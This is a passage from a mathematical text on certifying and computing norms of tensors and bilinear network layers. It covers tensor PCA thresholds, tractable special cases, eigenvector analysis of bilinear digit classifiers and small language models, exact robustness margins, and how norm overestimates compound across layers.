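With unlimited computing time, we could recover v whenever τ is well above √n by maximising T over the sphere. Below that scale no method works. The sum-of-squares method of Hopkins and colleagues needs τ of order n^(3/4), up to a logarithm. It finds the pseudo-expectation that maximises E[T(x, x, x)] and returns the direction of E[x]. If the certificate bounds the noise by ετ, the maximum is at least (1 − ε)τ, because v itself achieves that. The noise contributes at most ετ of this, so E[(v·x)³] is at least 1 − 2ε, and E[x] points nearly along v.

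The unfolding can recover v at the same scale, even though its certificate is only of order n. Let M be the n × n² unfolding of T. The noise makes MMᵀ approximately n² times the identity matrix, with deviations of order n^(3/2), and the signal adds τ² in the direction of v. The identity term loosens the upper bound on the norm, but it adds equally in every direction, so the top eigenvector of MMᵀ approximates v once τ² exceeds these deviations. The algorithm's running time is nearly linear in the number of entries. Hopkins and colleagues show that small adversarial changes to the tensor can make it fail, whereas the sum-of-squares method tolerates them.

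Local search needs a far stronger signal. At a random starting point, (v·x)² is about 1/n, so the signal's gradient 3τ(v·x)²v has length about 3τ/n. The noise contributes a gradient along v of order 1, so the search detects the signal only when τ is of order n. *Random Matrices, Intrinsic Freeness, and Sharp Non-Asymptotic Inequalities* (2025) gives the thresholds for tensors of every order. In the present scaling, without constants and logarithms, they are as follows.

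| Method | Signal needed at order d | Order 3 | Order 3, n = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing time | n^(1/2) | n^(1/2) | 28 |
| Sum-of-squares | n^(d/4) | n^(3/4) | 148 |
| Local search | n^((d−1)/2) | n | 784 |

More computing time makes weaker signals detectable at the same rate as it improves certificates. The *Kikuchi matrix*, a construction by Wein, El Alaoui and Moore, shows this simply at order four. Suppose each entry of the tensor is noise plus a signal of λ times a product of four hidden signs. The matrix has one row and one column for every set of ℓ coordinates. Its entry for sets S and S′ is the tensor entry indexed by the four coordinates that are in one set but not the other, or zero if there aren't exactly four such coordinates. Each row then has about D = ℓ²n²/4 nonzero entries. The signal part of the matrix has eigenvalue λD, with an eigenvector that lists the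 product of the hidden signs in each set. The noise part has norm at most about √(2Dℓ ln n). The signal therefore becomes detectable when λn², the spectral norm of the signal tensor, exceeds about n√(8 ln n/ℓ). Quadrupling ℓ halves the necessary signal, but the matrix has roughly n^ℓ rows.

### Proved limits and conjectured ones

Each lower bound above concerns one kind of algorithm. Hopkins and colleagues, for example, rule out only degree-four certificates below n^(3/4). The stronger claim that no polynomial-time algorithm detects signals much weaker than n^(d/4) is a conjecture. If it holds, no polynomial-time certifier for random cubics can improve on n^(3/4) by a power of n, because such a certifier would detect weaker signals.

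NP-hardness doesn't settle the conjecture, because it concerns the worst tensors rather than typical ones. A proof of the conjecture would also prove P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could find an input with value near τ whenever one existed.

The evidence is that several broad families of algorithms, including low-degree polynomials in the entries, all fail at the same scale. Above that scale, such polynomials succeed. *A Smooth Computational Transition in Tensor PCA* (2025) analyses a test that adds up products of entries. The test's average is zero for pure noise and many times its standard deviation once the signal is strong enough. Tang and colleagues, whose lower bound for arbitrary tensors rests on a similar conjecture about cumulants, also use a planted Gaussian tensor to study the tensor cut norm, a relative of the spectral norm that measures sums over blocks of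 entries. Again assuming that low-degree polynomials are as good as any fast test, they show that fast approximations of the cut norm must be off by about n^(d/4 − 1/2) in the worst case.

Researchers had conjectured that gradient methods need the local-search signal of n^((d−1)/2). *Near-Optimal Tensor PCA via Normalized Stochastic Gradient Ascent with Overparameterization* (2025) gives a gradient method that beats this threshold from order four upwards by replacing the unknown vector with a larger set of parameters. At order four it needs a signal of about n, which matches sum-of-squares, instead of n^(3/2). At order three it still needs n. The result is consistent with the n^(d/4) conjecture for all polynomial-time algorithms, but it is a reason to read "local methods fail" as a claim about the particular methods that people had analysed.

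### A random layer is not a random tensor

A bilinear layer with random weights has much more structure than the Gaussian model. If the layer has n = 784 inputs, n outputs and n hidden units, its 3n² weights (about 1.8 million) determine all 482 million entries of its interaction tensor. The tensor is a sum of 784 rank-one tensors, one for each hidden unit. Dartois and McKenna also bound the norms of random sums of this type with complex entries.

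Let the weights be independent Gaussians of variance 1/n, so that each row of W and V and each column of P has length about 1. The rows w and v of a single hidden unit are nearly perpendicular, so the input x = (w + v)/√2 makes the product (w·x)(v·x) about 1/2. The other units add little, so the layer's output has length about 0.5. A tensor of independent Gaussians with the same variance per entry, 1/n², would have norm at most about 3.04/√n, or 0.11, which is less than a quarter of the output length obtained from one hidden unit.

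The unfolding also gives a much tighter bound here. With symmetric slices, the unfolded tensor is P times a matrix with one row per hidden unit. P has norm about 2, and the rows are nearly perpendicular with length about 1/√2, so the bound is about 1.5. This is at most three times the longest output. For layers with as many hidden units as inputs, the ratio of the bound to the longest output does not grow with n, whereas for the Gaussian cubic it grows like √n.

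The advantage shrinks as the layer gets wider. With H hidden units, P has norm about 1 + √(H/n), so the unfolding bound rises, while the output a single unit can produce stays near 0.5. The bound for a Gaussian tensor with the same variance per entry is (3.04√H)/n. It reaches 0.5 only when H is about 0.027n², or roughly 17,000 hidden units for 784 inputs.

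## Tensors whose norm can be computed

The layers that encode cliques have an output for every edge, and those that encode colourings have as many outputs as inputs. If a layer has only a few outputs, we can try output directions one at a time, solving one eigenvalue problem for each. The norm is also easier to compute when a layer has few hidden units or few inputs, for similar reasons. It is easy to compute for tensors of any size with perpendicular components, and for tensors with nonnegative entries if we measure the input's length differently.

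### Few outputs

The norm σ of a layer f with m outputs is the largest value of ‖Q_u‖ over unit vectors u with m entries. Here Q_u is the matrix of the quadratic form u·f(x), and ‖Q_u‖ is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. The number of inputs affects only the size of Q_u.

Take a δ-net, a list of output directions with a member within distance δ of every unit vector. Let M be the largest ‖Q_u‖ on the list, let u* be a direction with ‖Q_u*‖ = σ, and let u be a member of the list within δ of u*. Since Q_u depends linearly on u, the triangle inequality gives

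σ ≤ ‖Q_u‖ + ‖Q_(u*−u)‖ ≤ M + δσ.

So σ lies between M and M/(1 − δ).

Adding unit vectors that are more than δ away from all the earlier ones, until no more fit, produces a net. The balls of radius δ/2 around these vectors don't overlap, and they all lie in a ball of radius 1 + δ/2, so the net has at most (1 + 2/δ)^m vectors. For ten outputs and δ = 1/2, approximating the norm within a factor of 2 therefore takes at most 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, eigenvalue problems. The ten coordinate outputs alone give a factor of √10, or about 3.16.

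With δ = 1/2, the net approximates σ to within a factor of 8/7, which is much better than this proof shows. By the covering argument for arbitrary tensors, ‖Q_z‖ ≥ σ|z·u*| for any unit vector z. If z is within δ of u*, then z·u* ≥ 1 − δ²/2, which is 7/8 for δ = 1/2. A factor of 2 needs only δ = 1, for which at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 directions are enough.

The list that He and colleagues use for blocks of coordinates, with entries −1, 0 and 1, does better still. With ten outputs, a single block covers the whole output space, and the list has 29,524 directions. Every unit vector has a cosine of at least 0.797 with one of these directions or its negative, so dividing M by 0.797 gives a certified upper bound that is at most 1.26 times the norm. At a tenth of a second per eigenvalue problem, this takes about 50 minutes.

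Higher accuracy requires a finer list. *Complexity and computation for the spectral norm and nuclear norm* (Hu, Jiang and Li, 2023) uses a grid of angles, like lines of latitude and longitude, with spacing π/q. The nearest grid point differs from a given direction by at most π/(2q) in each of the m − 1 angles, so the cosine of the angle between them is at least 1 − π²(m − 1)/(8q²). A relative error of ε therefore requires roughly (π²(m − 1)/(8ε))^((m−1)/2) matrices. The times below are for random m × 50 × 50 tensors with a guaranteed error of one per cent.

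| Outputs m | Matrices, approximately | CPU seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 247 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 7,100 | 99 |
| 5 | 240,000 | 2,200 |

For ten outputs, the same formula gives about 5 × 10¹³ matrices. Hu and colleagues tested tensors whose norms they already knew and found that the actual errors were about a third of the guaranteed bounds. Randomly drawn directions did better than the grid once there were enough of them, because the grid's points are concentrated near the poles.

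For a fixed number of outputs, the grid's cost is polynomial in 1/ε. Hu and colleagues also prove a stronger result, that the cost can be polynomial in the number of correct digits. For a bilinear layer, their argument amounts to asking whether some unit input gives a squared output length of exactly α. With unknowns x, u and a single number t, the equations are

xᵀQ_k x = t u_k for each output k, |x|² = t² and |u|² = αt²,

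where Q_k is the slice for output k. If t = 0, all the unknowns are zero. Any nonzero solution therefore rescales to t = 1, where x is a unit vector with |f(x)|² = α. The squared length varies continuously over the sphere, so it takes every value between its minimum and σ². We can start with an interval that contains σ² and halve it repeatedly, solving one such system each time.

The system has only m + 2 equations, and Barvinok's algorithm takes p^O(q²) operations to decide whether q homogeneous quadratic equations in p unknowns have a nonzero solution. For ten outputs, q is 12, so the exponent is on the order of 144, and Hu and colleagues call the method impractical. For tensors of higher order, the norm can be computed in polynomial time if all but two of the dimensions are fixed, but computing it is NP-hard if three can grow.

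A layer with few outputs belongs to this class, but a layer with many outputs may belong to it too. If the unfolding with the outputs as rows has rank r, we can rotate the output space so that all but r outputs are always zero. If the singular values after the first r are small but not zero, discarding them changes the norm by at most the largest one discarded, because the unfolding bound applies to the discarded part.

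### Few hidden units

The output of a layer with H hidden units depends on the input x only through the 2H numbers w_a·x and v_a·x, where w_a and v_a are the rows of W and V for unit a. These rows span a space S of dimension at most 2H. The part of x perpendicular to S adds to the length of x without changing the output, so among inputs of a fixed length, one in S gives the longest output. Writing x in an orthonormal basis of S therefore gives a layer with at most 2H inputs and the same norm. The outputs are combinations of the H columns of P, so a rotation of the output space leaves at most H nonzero output coordinates.

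With 784 inputs, three hidden units and ten outputs, the interaction tensor has 6.1 million entries. After both reductions it is at most 3 × 6 × 6, with 108 entries, and about 247 eigenvalue problems of size 6 × 6 give the norm to within one per cent. For a single hidden unit there is a formula. If p is its column of P, the norm is

|p| (|w||v| + |w·v|)/2,

since the symmetric matrix (wvᵀ + vwᵀ)/2 has the eigenvalues (w·v ± |w||v|)/2 and no other nonzero ones.

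The reduction takes time proportional to n for fixed H, but the search that follows takes time exponential in H, or in the number of outputs if that is smaller. To check whether a layer qualifies, we can count its hidden units or, for a wide layer with redundant weights, compute the rank of W and V stacked vertically. Few connections per unit are not enough, because graph layers don't qualify even though each unit is connected to only two inputs.

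A narrow first layer also limits the layers after it. If the first bilinear layer has H hidden units, each additional bilinear layer doubles the degree, but the output still depends on at most 2H directions of the input.

### Few inputs and high degree

With two inputs, the maximum of a form g of any degree d comes from the roots of one polynomial. At a stationary point on the unit circle, the derivative along the circle is zero:

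x₁ ∂g/∂x₂ − x₂ ∂g/∂x₁ = 0.

The left-hand side is a form of degree d, so unless it is zero everywhere, at most d directions satisfy the equation. For the layer f(x) = (x₁², 2x₁x₂), the squared output is g = x₁⁴ + 4x₁²x₂², and the equation becomes 4x₁x₂(x₁² − 2x₂²) = 0. Its four solutions are the two axes, where g is 1 and 0, and the directions x₁ = ±√2 x₂, where g is 4/3. The norm is therefore 2/√3, as before.

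Friedland and Wang (2018), in *Spectral norm of a symmetric tensor and its computation*, extend this approach to more inputs by solving a system of polynomial equations for all the stationary points. For a fixed number n of inputs, the method takes at most on the order of d^(cn) arithmetic operations, for some constant c. This is polynomial in the degree d, as is the number of coefficients, which grows like d^(n−1). Their motivation is quantum physics, where a symmetric tensor of order d can describe d identical particles and its norm measures how entangled they are.

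*Tensors, entanglement, separability, and their complexity* (Friedland, 2026) gives a simpler proof using a net of unit vectors. The net consists of all nonzero vectors whose coordinates are multiples of 1/(nk) between −1 and 1, scaled to unit length, where k is a whole number. Every unit vector lies within 1/k of one of these (2nk + 1)ⁿ − 1 vectors. As with the net for random cubics, moving from a unit vector that attains the norm σ to the nearest vector in the net changes the value by at most dσ/k. So if M is the largest absolute value on the net and k is greater than d, the norm is at most M/(1 − d/k). For n = 3, d = 8 and a factor of 1.1, this requires k = 88 and about 148 million evaluations.

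As with output directions, the true error is much smaller, because the form is flat near its maximum. On a great circle through the best input, the form is a trigonometric polynomial of degree at most d in the angle θ. By Bernstein's inequality, its second derivative is at most d²σ in absolute value, so at angle θ from the best input the form has absolute value at least σ(1 − d²θ²/2). A grid of angles with q = 42 therefore needs only 1,723 evaluations to achieve the factor of 1.1.

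For n inputs and degree d, the number of evaluations grows roughly like (d/√ε)^(n−1). With three inputs, doubling the degree quadruples this number. Adding inputs increases it much faster, and with ten inputs the same guarantee at degree 8 takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ evaluations. A stack of L bilinear layers has degree 2^L, so a number polynomial in the degree is exponential in the depth. But we never need the polynomial's coefficients, because each evaluation is one run of the network.

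### Perpendicular components

A symmetric tensor of order three is *orthogonally decomposable* if its cubic form is

f(x) = λ₁(v₁·x)³ + … + λ_r(v_r·x)³

with perpendicular unit vectors v₁, …, v_r. We can take every λᵢ to be positive, since replacing vᵢ by −vᵢ changes its sign. Up to a rotation this is a sum of cubes of separate coordinates, and its norm is the largest coefficient. To see why, let cᵢ = vᵢ·x for a unit vector x. The squares cᵢ² add up to at most 1 and no |cᵢ| exceeds 1, so

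|f(x)| ≤ the sum of λᵢ|cᵢ|³ ≤ the sum of λᵢcᵢ² ≤ the largest λᵢ.

The matching vᵢ attains this value.

If we know only the tensor's entries, we still have to find the components. Power iteration on the tensor T replaces x by the vector T(x, x) and scales it back to unit length. T(x, x) is the sum of λᵢcᵢ²vᵢ, so apart from the scaling, each step squares λᵢcᵢ. The ratio of the second largest of these numbers to the largest is therefore squared too. If it starts at 0.9, it falls to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19, 0.03 and 0.001, and after the seventh step it is about one in a million. For a matrix, each step only multiplies the ratio of two components by a fixed number. *Orthogonal Decomposition of Symmetric Tensors* (2014) notes that the iteration fails only for starting points in a set of measure zero.

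Power iteration converges to the component with the largest λᵢ|cᵢ| at the starting point, which may not be the component with the largest coefficient. For example, with coefficients 3 and 2 and the start c = (0.5, 0.866), the products are 1.5 and 1.73, so the iteration finds the component with coefficient 2. *Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models* (2012) therefore subtracts each component it finds and runs the iteration again on the rest. Subtracting components this way can fail for other tensors but is safe here. After at most n rounds we have every component, and the largest coefficient is the norm. Each step takes about n³ operations, and no part of the procedure takes exponential time.

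It is also easy to check whether a symmetric tensor of order three is orthogonally decomposable, because this holds exactly when all its slices commute as matrices. Commuting symmetric matrices share a basis of perpendicular eigenvectors. In that basis every slice is diagonal, so an entry can be nonzero only if its first two indices agree, and by symmetry only if all three do. Such tensors are rare, with n(n + 1)/2 free parameters, or 307,720 at n = 784, compared with about 80.6 million for symmetric tensors in general. If a tensor is the sum of an orthogonally decomposable tensor and a remainder, its norm differs from the decomposable part's largest coefficient by at most the remainder's unfolding bound.

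*Convex recovery of tensors using nuclear norm penalization* (2015) uses a version for tensors that aren't symmetric, in which a separate rotation of each index makes the tensor diagonal. A bilinear layer needs less than that. Suppose different hidden units read perpendicular directions, so that w_a and v_a are both perpendicular to w_b and v_b whenever a ≠ b. Let σ_a be the norm of unit a by itself, from the formula for a single unit, and let x_a be the part of x in the span of w_a and v_a. These parts are perpendicular, so for a unit vector x

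|f(x)| ≤ the sum of σ_a|x_a|² ≤ the largest σ_a.

An input in the strongest unit's span attains this value, because all the other units output zero on it. The columns of P can be anything. Checking the condition takes about H²n operations. The layer can have at most n active units.

The same inequality also bounds the norm when the units overlap. If Π_a is the matrix that projects x onto x_a, the norm of any bilinear layer is at most the top eigenvalue of the sum of the matrices σ_aΠ_a. This bound is nearly exact if the units are nearly perpendicular, but it can be poor if they overlap a lot. In a graph layer it equals 1/√2 times the largest number of edges at any vertex. The bound is exact if no two edges share a vertex, but for the 5-cycle it gives 1.414, which is twice the true norm and worse than the unfolding bound of 1.

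### Nonnegative tensors

If no entry of a tensor is negative, replacing every coordinate of the input by its absolute value never decreases the output, so we need to search only nonnegative inputs to find the norm. *A unifying Perron-Frobenius theorem for nonnegative tensors via multi-homogeneous maps* (Gautier, Tudisco and Hein, 2018) starts from this fact. Nonnegative entries alone don't make the problem easy, because Nesterov's cubics have only zeros and ones as entries and their Euclidean norms are NP-hard to compute.

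When the coefficients are nonnegative, the problem becomes easy if we limit the sum of the d-th powers of the coordinates, where d is the degree, instead of the sum of their squares. For a cubic, let yᵢ = xᵢ³. The constraint is then that the yᵢ add up to at most 1, and each product xᵢxⱼxₖ becomes (yᵢyⱼyₖ)^(1/3), a geometric mean. Geometric means are concave, and so is a sum of them with nonnegative coefficients, so every local maximum is global. With squares instead of cubes, each exponent would be 1/2, the three exponents would add up to more than 1, and the function would no longer be concave.

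The squared output length of a graph layer is the degree-four form zᵀAz, where z = (x₁², …, xₙ²) and A is the graph's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every pair of neighbours and zeros elsewhere. If the fourth powers of the xᵢ must add up to 1, z is a unit vector and the maximum is the largest eigenvalue of A. This is 2 for the 5-cycle and about 2.48 for the 5-cycle with a chord. Under the Euclidean constraint, the maximum depends on the clique number instead. For a graph made of a separate triangle and four-vertex clique, the fourth-power constraint keeps local search from getting stuck at the triangle, because a quadratic form has no local maxima on the sphere below its global maximum.

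Perron-Frobenius theory, which originally described the largest eigenvalue of a nonnegative matrix, also supplies certificates. For a symmetric nonnegative tensor T of order three, choose any x with positive coordinates and let M be the largest of the ratios T(x, x)ᵢ/xᵢ². For any nonnegative z whose cubes add up to 1, the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means gives

zᵢzⱼzₖ ≤ xᵢxⱼxₖ ((zᵢ/xᵢ)³ + (zⱼ/xⱼ)³ + (zₖ/xₖ)³)/3.

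Multiplying by the entries of T and summing gives T(z, z, z) ≤ ∑ᵢ (zᵢ/xᵢ)³ xᵢT(x, x)ᵢ ≤ M, so every positive x gives an upper bound. The smallest ratio is a lower bound, because T(x, x, x) = ∑ᵢ xᵢT(x, x)ᵢ is at least that ratio when x is scaled to norm 1.

For the graph layer, the ratios are (Az)ᵢ/zᵢ. In the 5-cycle with a chord, starting with all entries of z equal gives bounds of 2 and 3. Replacing z by Az three times narrows them to 2.44 and 2.57.

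Gautier and Hein (2015), in *Tensor norm and maximal singular vectors of non-negative tensors*, give a power method for nonnegative tensors of any order. The two bounds never get worse and both converge to the norm, and the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per step. Each slot can have its own exponent. For a bilinear layer with Euclidean output length, they require an input exponent of at least 4, the value used for the graph layer. They also assume that the nonzero entries connect all the coordinates. According to *Shifted and extrapolated power methods for tensor ℓᵖ-eigenpairs* (2019), this assumption is unnecessary for symmetric tensors when the exponent is greater than d.

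In the extreme case, each coordinate has its own limit, as the brightness of a pixel does. A nonnegative network then produces its largest output when every input is at its maximum, so one run of the network computes that output.

These results also give an upper bound on the Euclidean norm, because if an input has Euclidean length 1, the d-th powers of its entries add up to at most 1. The bound can be too high by a factor of up to n^(d/2 − 1), the same worst-case factor as for the unfolding.

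We check whether a layer qualifies by looking at its interaction tensor rather than its weights, because negative weights can cancel. For example, the layer f(x) = (x₁², 2x₁x₂) has a −1 in both V and P, but its tensor has no negative entries. A tensor with negative entries may also qualify, because flipping the signs of some inputs or outputs doesn't change the norm. It qualifies if we can choose signs so that, for every nonzero entry B[k,i,j], the signs of output k and inputs i and j multiply to the sign of that entry. These conditions are parity equations, so Gaussian elimination either finds such signs or shows that none exist.

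## A trained bilinear classifier and deeper polynomial networks

A classifier for handwritten digits has ten outputs, few enough that we can try output directions one at a time. If it has only one bilinear layer, ordinary matrix computations also give its exact behaviour on any single output and near any single image. With a second layer, these computations no longer give most of the exact answers. In the wide layers of a language model, finding the maximum length of the whole output is also infeasible.

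### Eigenvectors of a digit classifier

Pearce and colleagues trained such classifiers on MNIST, which contains 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains images of clothing. Each network multiplies the image by an embedding matrix, applies one bilinear layer without biases, and uses a final matrix to produce a score for each of the ten classes. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Each class has its own symmetric matrix, whose eigenvectors we can display as images.

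Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues are far from zero. For the digit 5, the two leading positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors respond to features that count against a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right. On Fashion-MNIST, the eigenvectors mostly detect edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. An eigenvector v contributes λ(v·x)² for an image x, so its contribution is the same for x and −x, and is small when x overlaps both the positive and the negative parts of v.

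In their earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues kept only the ten eigenvalues with the largest absolute values for each digit, in a network of width 300, and lost less than one per cent of accuracy. Retraining from a different random start gives similar leading eigenvectors, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a task with a known answer. A public challenge had asked researchers to work out the rule behind a classifier that answers "true" for images similar to one particular handwritten 1 or to its negative. The team trained a bilinear network on the same task (this one needed biases) and decomposed the difference between its two scores. The decomposition had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector was the target image.

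The eigenvectors can also be used to attack the network. Adding the leading eigenvector for 3 to an image might raise several scores, because eigenvectors for different digits overlap. Pearce and colleagues therefore put a set of leading eigenvectors into a matrix and used its pseudoinverse to find a mask for each eigenvector that has dot product 1 with that eigenvector and 0 with the others. The mask for a 3 doesn't look like a 3, but adding it to test images lowered accuracy much more than adding the same mask with its pixels shuffled, and the network misclassified many of the images as 3s. In a network trained without noise, the eigenvectors had picked up stray pixels near the border, and a mask confined to border pixels that are active in under one per cent of images was enough for an attack. Building the masks required no training and no runs of the network. Like any search, this method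 gives only a lower bound on the worst case.

### Layers inside a language model

A layer in the middle of a language model has no classes to decompose, so Pearce and colleagues took u from the directions found by sparse autoencoders. These learn a long list of directions and approximately reproduce the layer's output using a few at a time. Their smallest language model had six layers and 33 million parameters and was trained on simple children's stories. One direction in it combines negations such as "not" with words of positive or negative sentiment. The matrix for that direction has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Their two eigenvectors alone give an approximation whose correlation with the true output is 0.66, or 0.76 on inputs where that direction is active.

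Across three models, the largest with 335 million parameters, most directions had a correlation above 0.75 with their two-eigenvector approximations, again on inputs where the feature was active. The correlation depends heavily on how the autoencoder was trained. In one comparison, training it 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error only fell from 0.17 to 0.15. So the low rank depends partly on which directions were chosen, and other directions in the same layer may not have it.

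### What one layer gives exactly

For bounds over images, we first have to absorb the embedding matrix E into the layer by replacing W and V with WE and VE. Pearce and colleagues compute eigenvectors in the embedding space, where lengths differ from lengths in pixels. After this step, let Q_k be the 784 × 784 matrix for class k. Over all images of length at most 1, score k ranges from the smallest eigenvalue of Q_k to the largest. (If all the eigenvalues have the same sign, zero replaces one end, because the ball includes the blank image.)

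For the margin of class a over class b, the matrix is Q_a − Q_b, and its top eigenvalue is the largest margin. Bounding the two scores separately can give a looser bound. In the two-input layer f(x) = (x₁², 2x₁x₂), the first score is at most 1 and the second is at least −1, which gives an upper bound of 2 on the margin. The difference matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 0), and its top eigenvalue is (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so 45 eigendecompositions give the exact maximum and minimum of every margin.

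These are extremes over all images, and a user usually cares about the neighbourhood of one. Suppose the network correctly assigns an image x₀ to class a. Can a change δ of length at most r make class b win? With M = Q_a − Q_b, we need the minimum of

g(δ) = (x₀ + δ)ᵀM(x₀ + δ) over |δ| ≤ r.

Numerical analysts call this a trust-region problem. M usually has negative eigenvalues, so g isn't convex, but we can still find the global minimum. Look for a number ν ≥ 0 such that M + νI has no negative eigenvalue and

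(M + νI)δ = −Mx₀ with |δ| = r.

(If M itself has no negative eigenvalue, ν = 0 with |δ| ≤ r is also allowed.) Then for any other change δ′ of length at most r,

g(δ′) ≥ g(δ′) + ν(|δ′|² − r²) ≥ g(δ) + ν(|δ|² − r²) = g(δ).

The first step holds because |δ′| ≤ r. The second holds because the middle expression is convex in δ′ and, by the equation for δ, its gradient is zero at δ′ = δ. So ν can be used both to find the answer and to certify it.

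We find ν by writing the equation in the eigenvector basis of M. If x₀ has coordinates cᵢ in this basis and the eigenvalues are μᵢ, then δ has coordinates −μᵢcᵢ/(μᵢ + ν). These shrink as ν grows, so bisection finds the ν that gives δ length r. (When x₀ has no component along the eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue, we may have to add a multiple of that eigenvector to δ to reach length r.) We solve nine such problems per image, one for each rival class, and all of them reuse the 45 decompositions.

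In the two-input layer, the point x₀ = (1, 0) has scores 1 and 0. For r = 0.2, the solution is ν ≈ 5.65 and δ ≈ (−0.127, 0.154), and the worst margin is 0.492. The margin first reaches zero on the line x₁ = 2x₂, at distance 1/√5 ≈ 0.447 from x₀, so no smaller change can alter the prediction.

Biases cause no trouble here, because they only add linear and constant terms to g.

In *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024) train networks using the worst score in a Euclidean ball. The networks have one hidden layer, in which each unit applies the same quadratic polynomial to a linear function of the input. The sign of a single output gives the class. They prove that a semidefinite program finds the weights with the best worst-case training objective if the network is wide enough. A second semidefinite program computes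 the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary.

On a small breast-cancer data set, an attack of size 0.9 on every feature left their network 76 per cent accurate, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of network trained normally. The attack takes a single gradient-based step, so both networks' worst-case accuracy could be lower.

### More outputs, or a second layer

The maximum length of the whole score vector is harder to compute than the maximum of any single score, but with ten classes, the list of output directions from the previous section still gives it to within a factor of 1.26. Each bilinear layer in the small story model has 512 outputs, so a list that guaranteed even a factor of 2 would need more than 10²⁷ directions.

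In a two-layer network, maximizing even a single output can be as hard as the clique problem. If the second layer sums the squared outputs of a graph layer, the network's single output has maximum 1 − 1/ω on the unit ball, where ω is the graph's clique number. The eigenvalue methods above do not apply to this network.

The decomposition itself still works, one layer at a time. Take an output of the second layer, with eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenvectors vᵢ. Each vᵢ is a direction in the output space of the first layer, so it has its own matrix Q_i there, and the network computes

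λ₁(xᵀQ₁x)² + λ₂(xᵀQ₂x)² + ….

Decomposing every Q_i gives a tree of eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues did this for a two-layer digit network and found that each digit typically has one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue in the second layer. For the digit 6, the positive branch responds to sharp strokes of a 6, and the negative branch seems to penalise shapes that only vaguely resemble one. The number of first-layer eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth, and Pearce and colleagues doubt that the full tree is useful for very large models.

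Spectra like these could give a decent certificate. Order the eigenvalues from the largest down, let λ₂⁺ be λ₂ or zero, whichever is larger, and let σ be any upper bound on the norm of the first layer. Assume λ₁ is positive. The numbers xᵀQ_i x are the coordinates of the first layer's output, so their squares add up to at most σ² for a unit input. Hence

output ≤ λ₁‖Q₁‖² + λ₂⁺σ².

If λ₂⁺ is small, even a crude σ loosens the bound only slightly. The bound is valid for any weights, and low rank only makes it tighter. It can still be well above the true maximum if the negative branch is active on the inputs that make the positive branch large.

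*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) reports low-rank structure in small networks of several stacked bilinear layers, which gives some reason to hope for such spectra. It also warns that deeper networks may involve interactions across layers that are harder to interpret.

ReLU networks, whose units replace negative numbers with zero, show a similar difference between shallow and deeper networks. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, studied a semidefinite certificate for a restricted form of the attack problem. The certificate is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions, but usually too conservative for several.

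### How overestimates multiply

The obvious way to bound a deep network is to bound each layer and combine the results. If layer ℓ has norm σ_ℓ, an input of length R gives an output of length at most σ_ℓR². Feeding each bound into the next layer gives, for three layers,

σ₃σ₂²σ₁⁴R⁸.

The first layer's norm has exponent 4 because two later layers each square it. If we overestimate every norm by a factor γ, the combined bound for L layers is too high by

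γ^(1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(L−1)) = γ^(2^L − 1).

A factor of 2 per layer becomes 8 at two layers, 128 at three and 32,768 at four. A 1% error per layer would grow to a factor of 1.9 at six layers and about 5 × 10¹⁷ at twelve.

Attention makes this worse. When attention uses a product of two attention patterns instead of a softmax, each layer has degree five, so a factor of 2 per layer becomes 2⁶ = 64 after two layers.

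Multiplying layer norms can overestimate a network's norm even when each layer's norm is exact. Applying the layer f(x) = (x₁², 2x₁x₂) twice gives (x₁⁴, 4x₁³x₂), whose maximum length on the unit circle is √2.048, or about 1.431, at x₁² = 0.8. The product of the exact norms is larger, (2/√3)³ or about 1.540, because the input that maximises the length of the first layer's output doesn't produce an output in the direction that the second layer stretches most. Using the unfolding bound √2 for each layer gives a combined bound of 2.828, almost twice the true value.

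These factors matter less when we use the bound to find how long an input can be while every output stays below some limit. For a plain stack of L bilinear layers without biases, the bound grows like R^(2^L) with input length R, so we find the safe radius by taking a 2^L-th root. The resulting radius is too small by a factor of γ^(1 − 1/2^L), which is less than γ at any depth. With γ = 2 and three layers, the output bound is 128 times too high, but the safe radius is too small by a factor of only 1.83.

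### Residual connections and normalisation

Most language models have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so a layer computes x + f(x). If f has norm σ, an input of length R gives an output of length at most R + σR². When R is small, the first term dominates, so errors in σ have little effect on the bound. The table shows the bound after three such layers when every true norm is 1.

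| Input length | Bound from exact norms | Bound with norms doubled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.137 | 0.193 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 42 | 903 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 1.49 × 10⁸ | 1.56 × 10¹⁰ | 105 |

However, each output now has terms of every degree from 1 to 2^L, so its maximum is no longer the norm of a single symmetric tensor in the inputs.

Normalisation stops the growth. RMS normalisation, a common kind, rescales a vector of n numbers to length √n before it enters a layer. The layer's output then has length at most nσ, regardless of the earlier layers. If the network also has residual connections, the bounds for successive layers add instead of multiplying, so overestimating each norm by a factor of γ raises the final bound by at most a factor of γ. However, normalisation can make a network more sensitive, because rescaling a very short vector magnifies small changes in it.

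Normalisation also turns each output of the network from a polynomial into a ratio of polynomials with a positive denominator. A bilinear layer is quadratic, so dividing its input by a length divides its output by the square of that length, and the squared length is a polynomial. The predicted class depends only on the numerators, so it is still determined by the signs of polynomials, and their degree still grows exponentially with depth. In a plain stack without residual connections or biases, normalisation only rescales the final output and never changes the predicted class.

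### Are trained layers hard cases?

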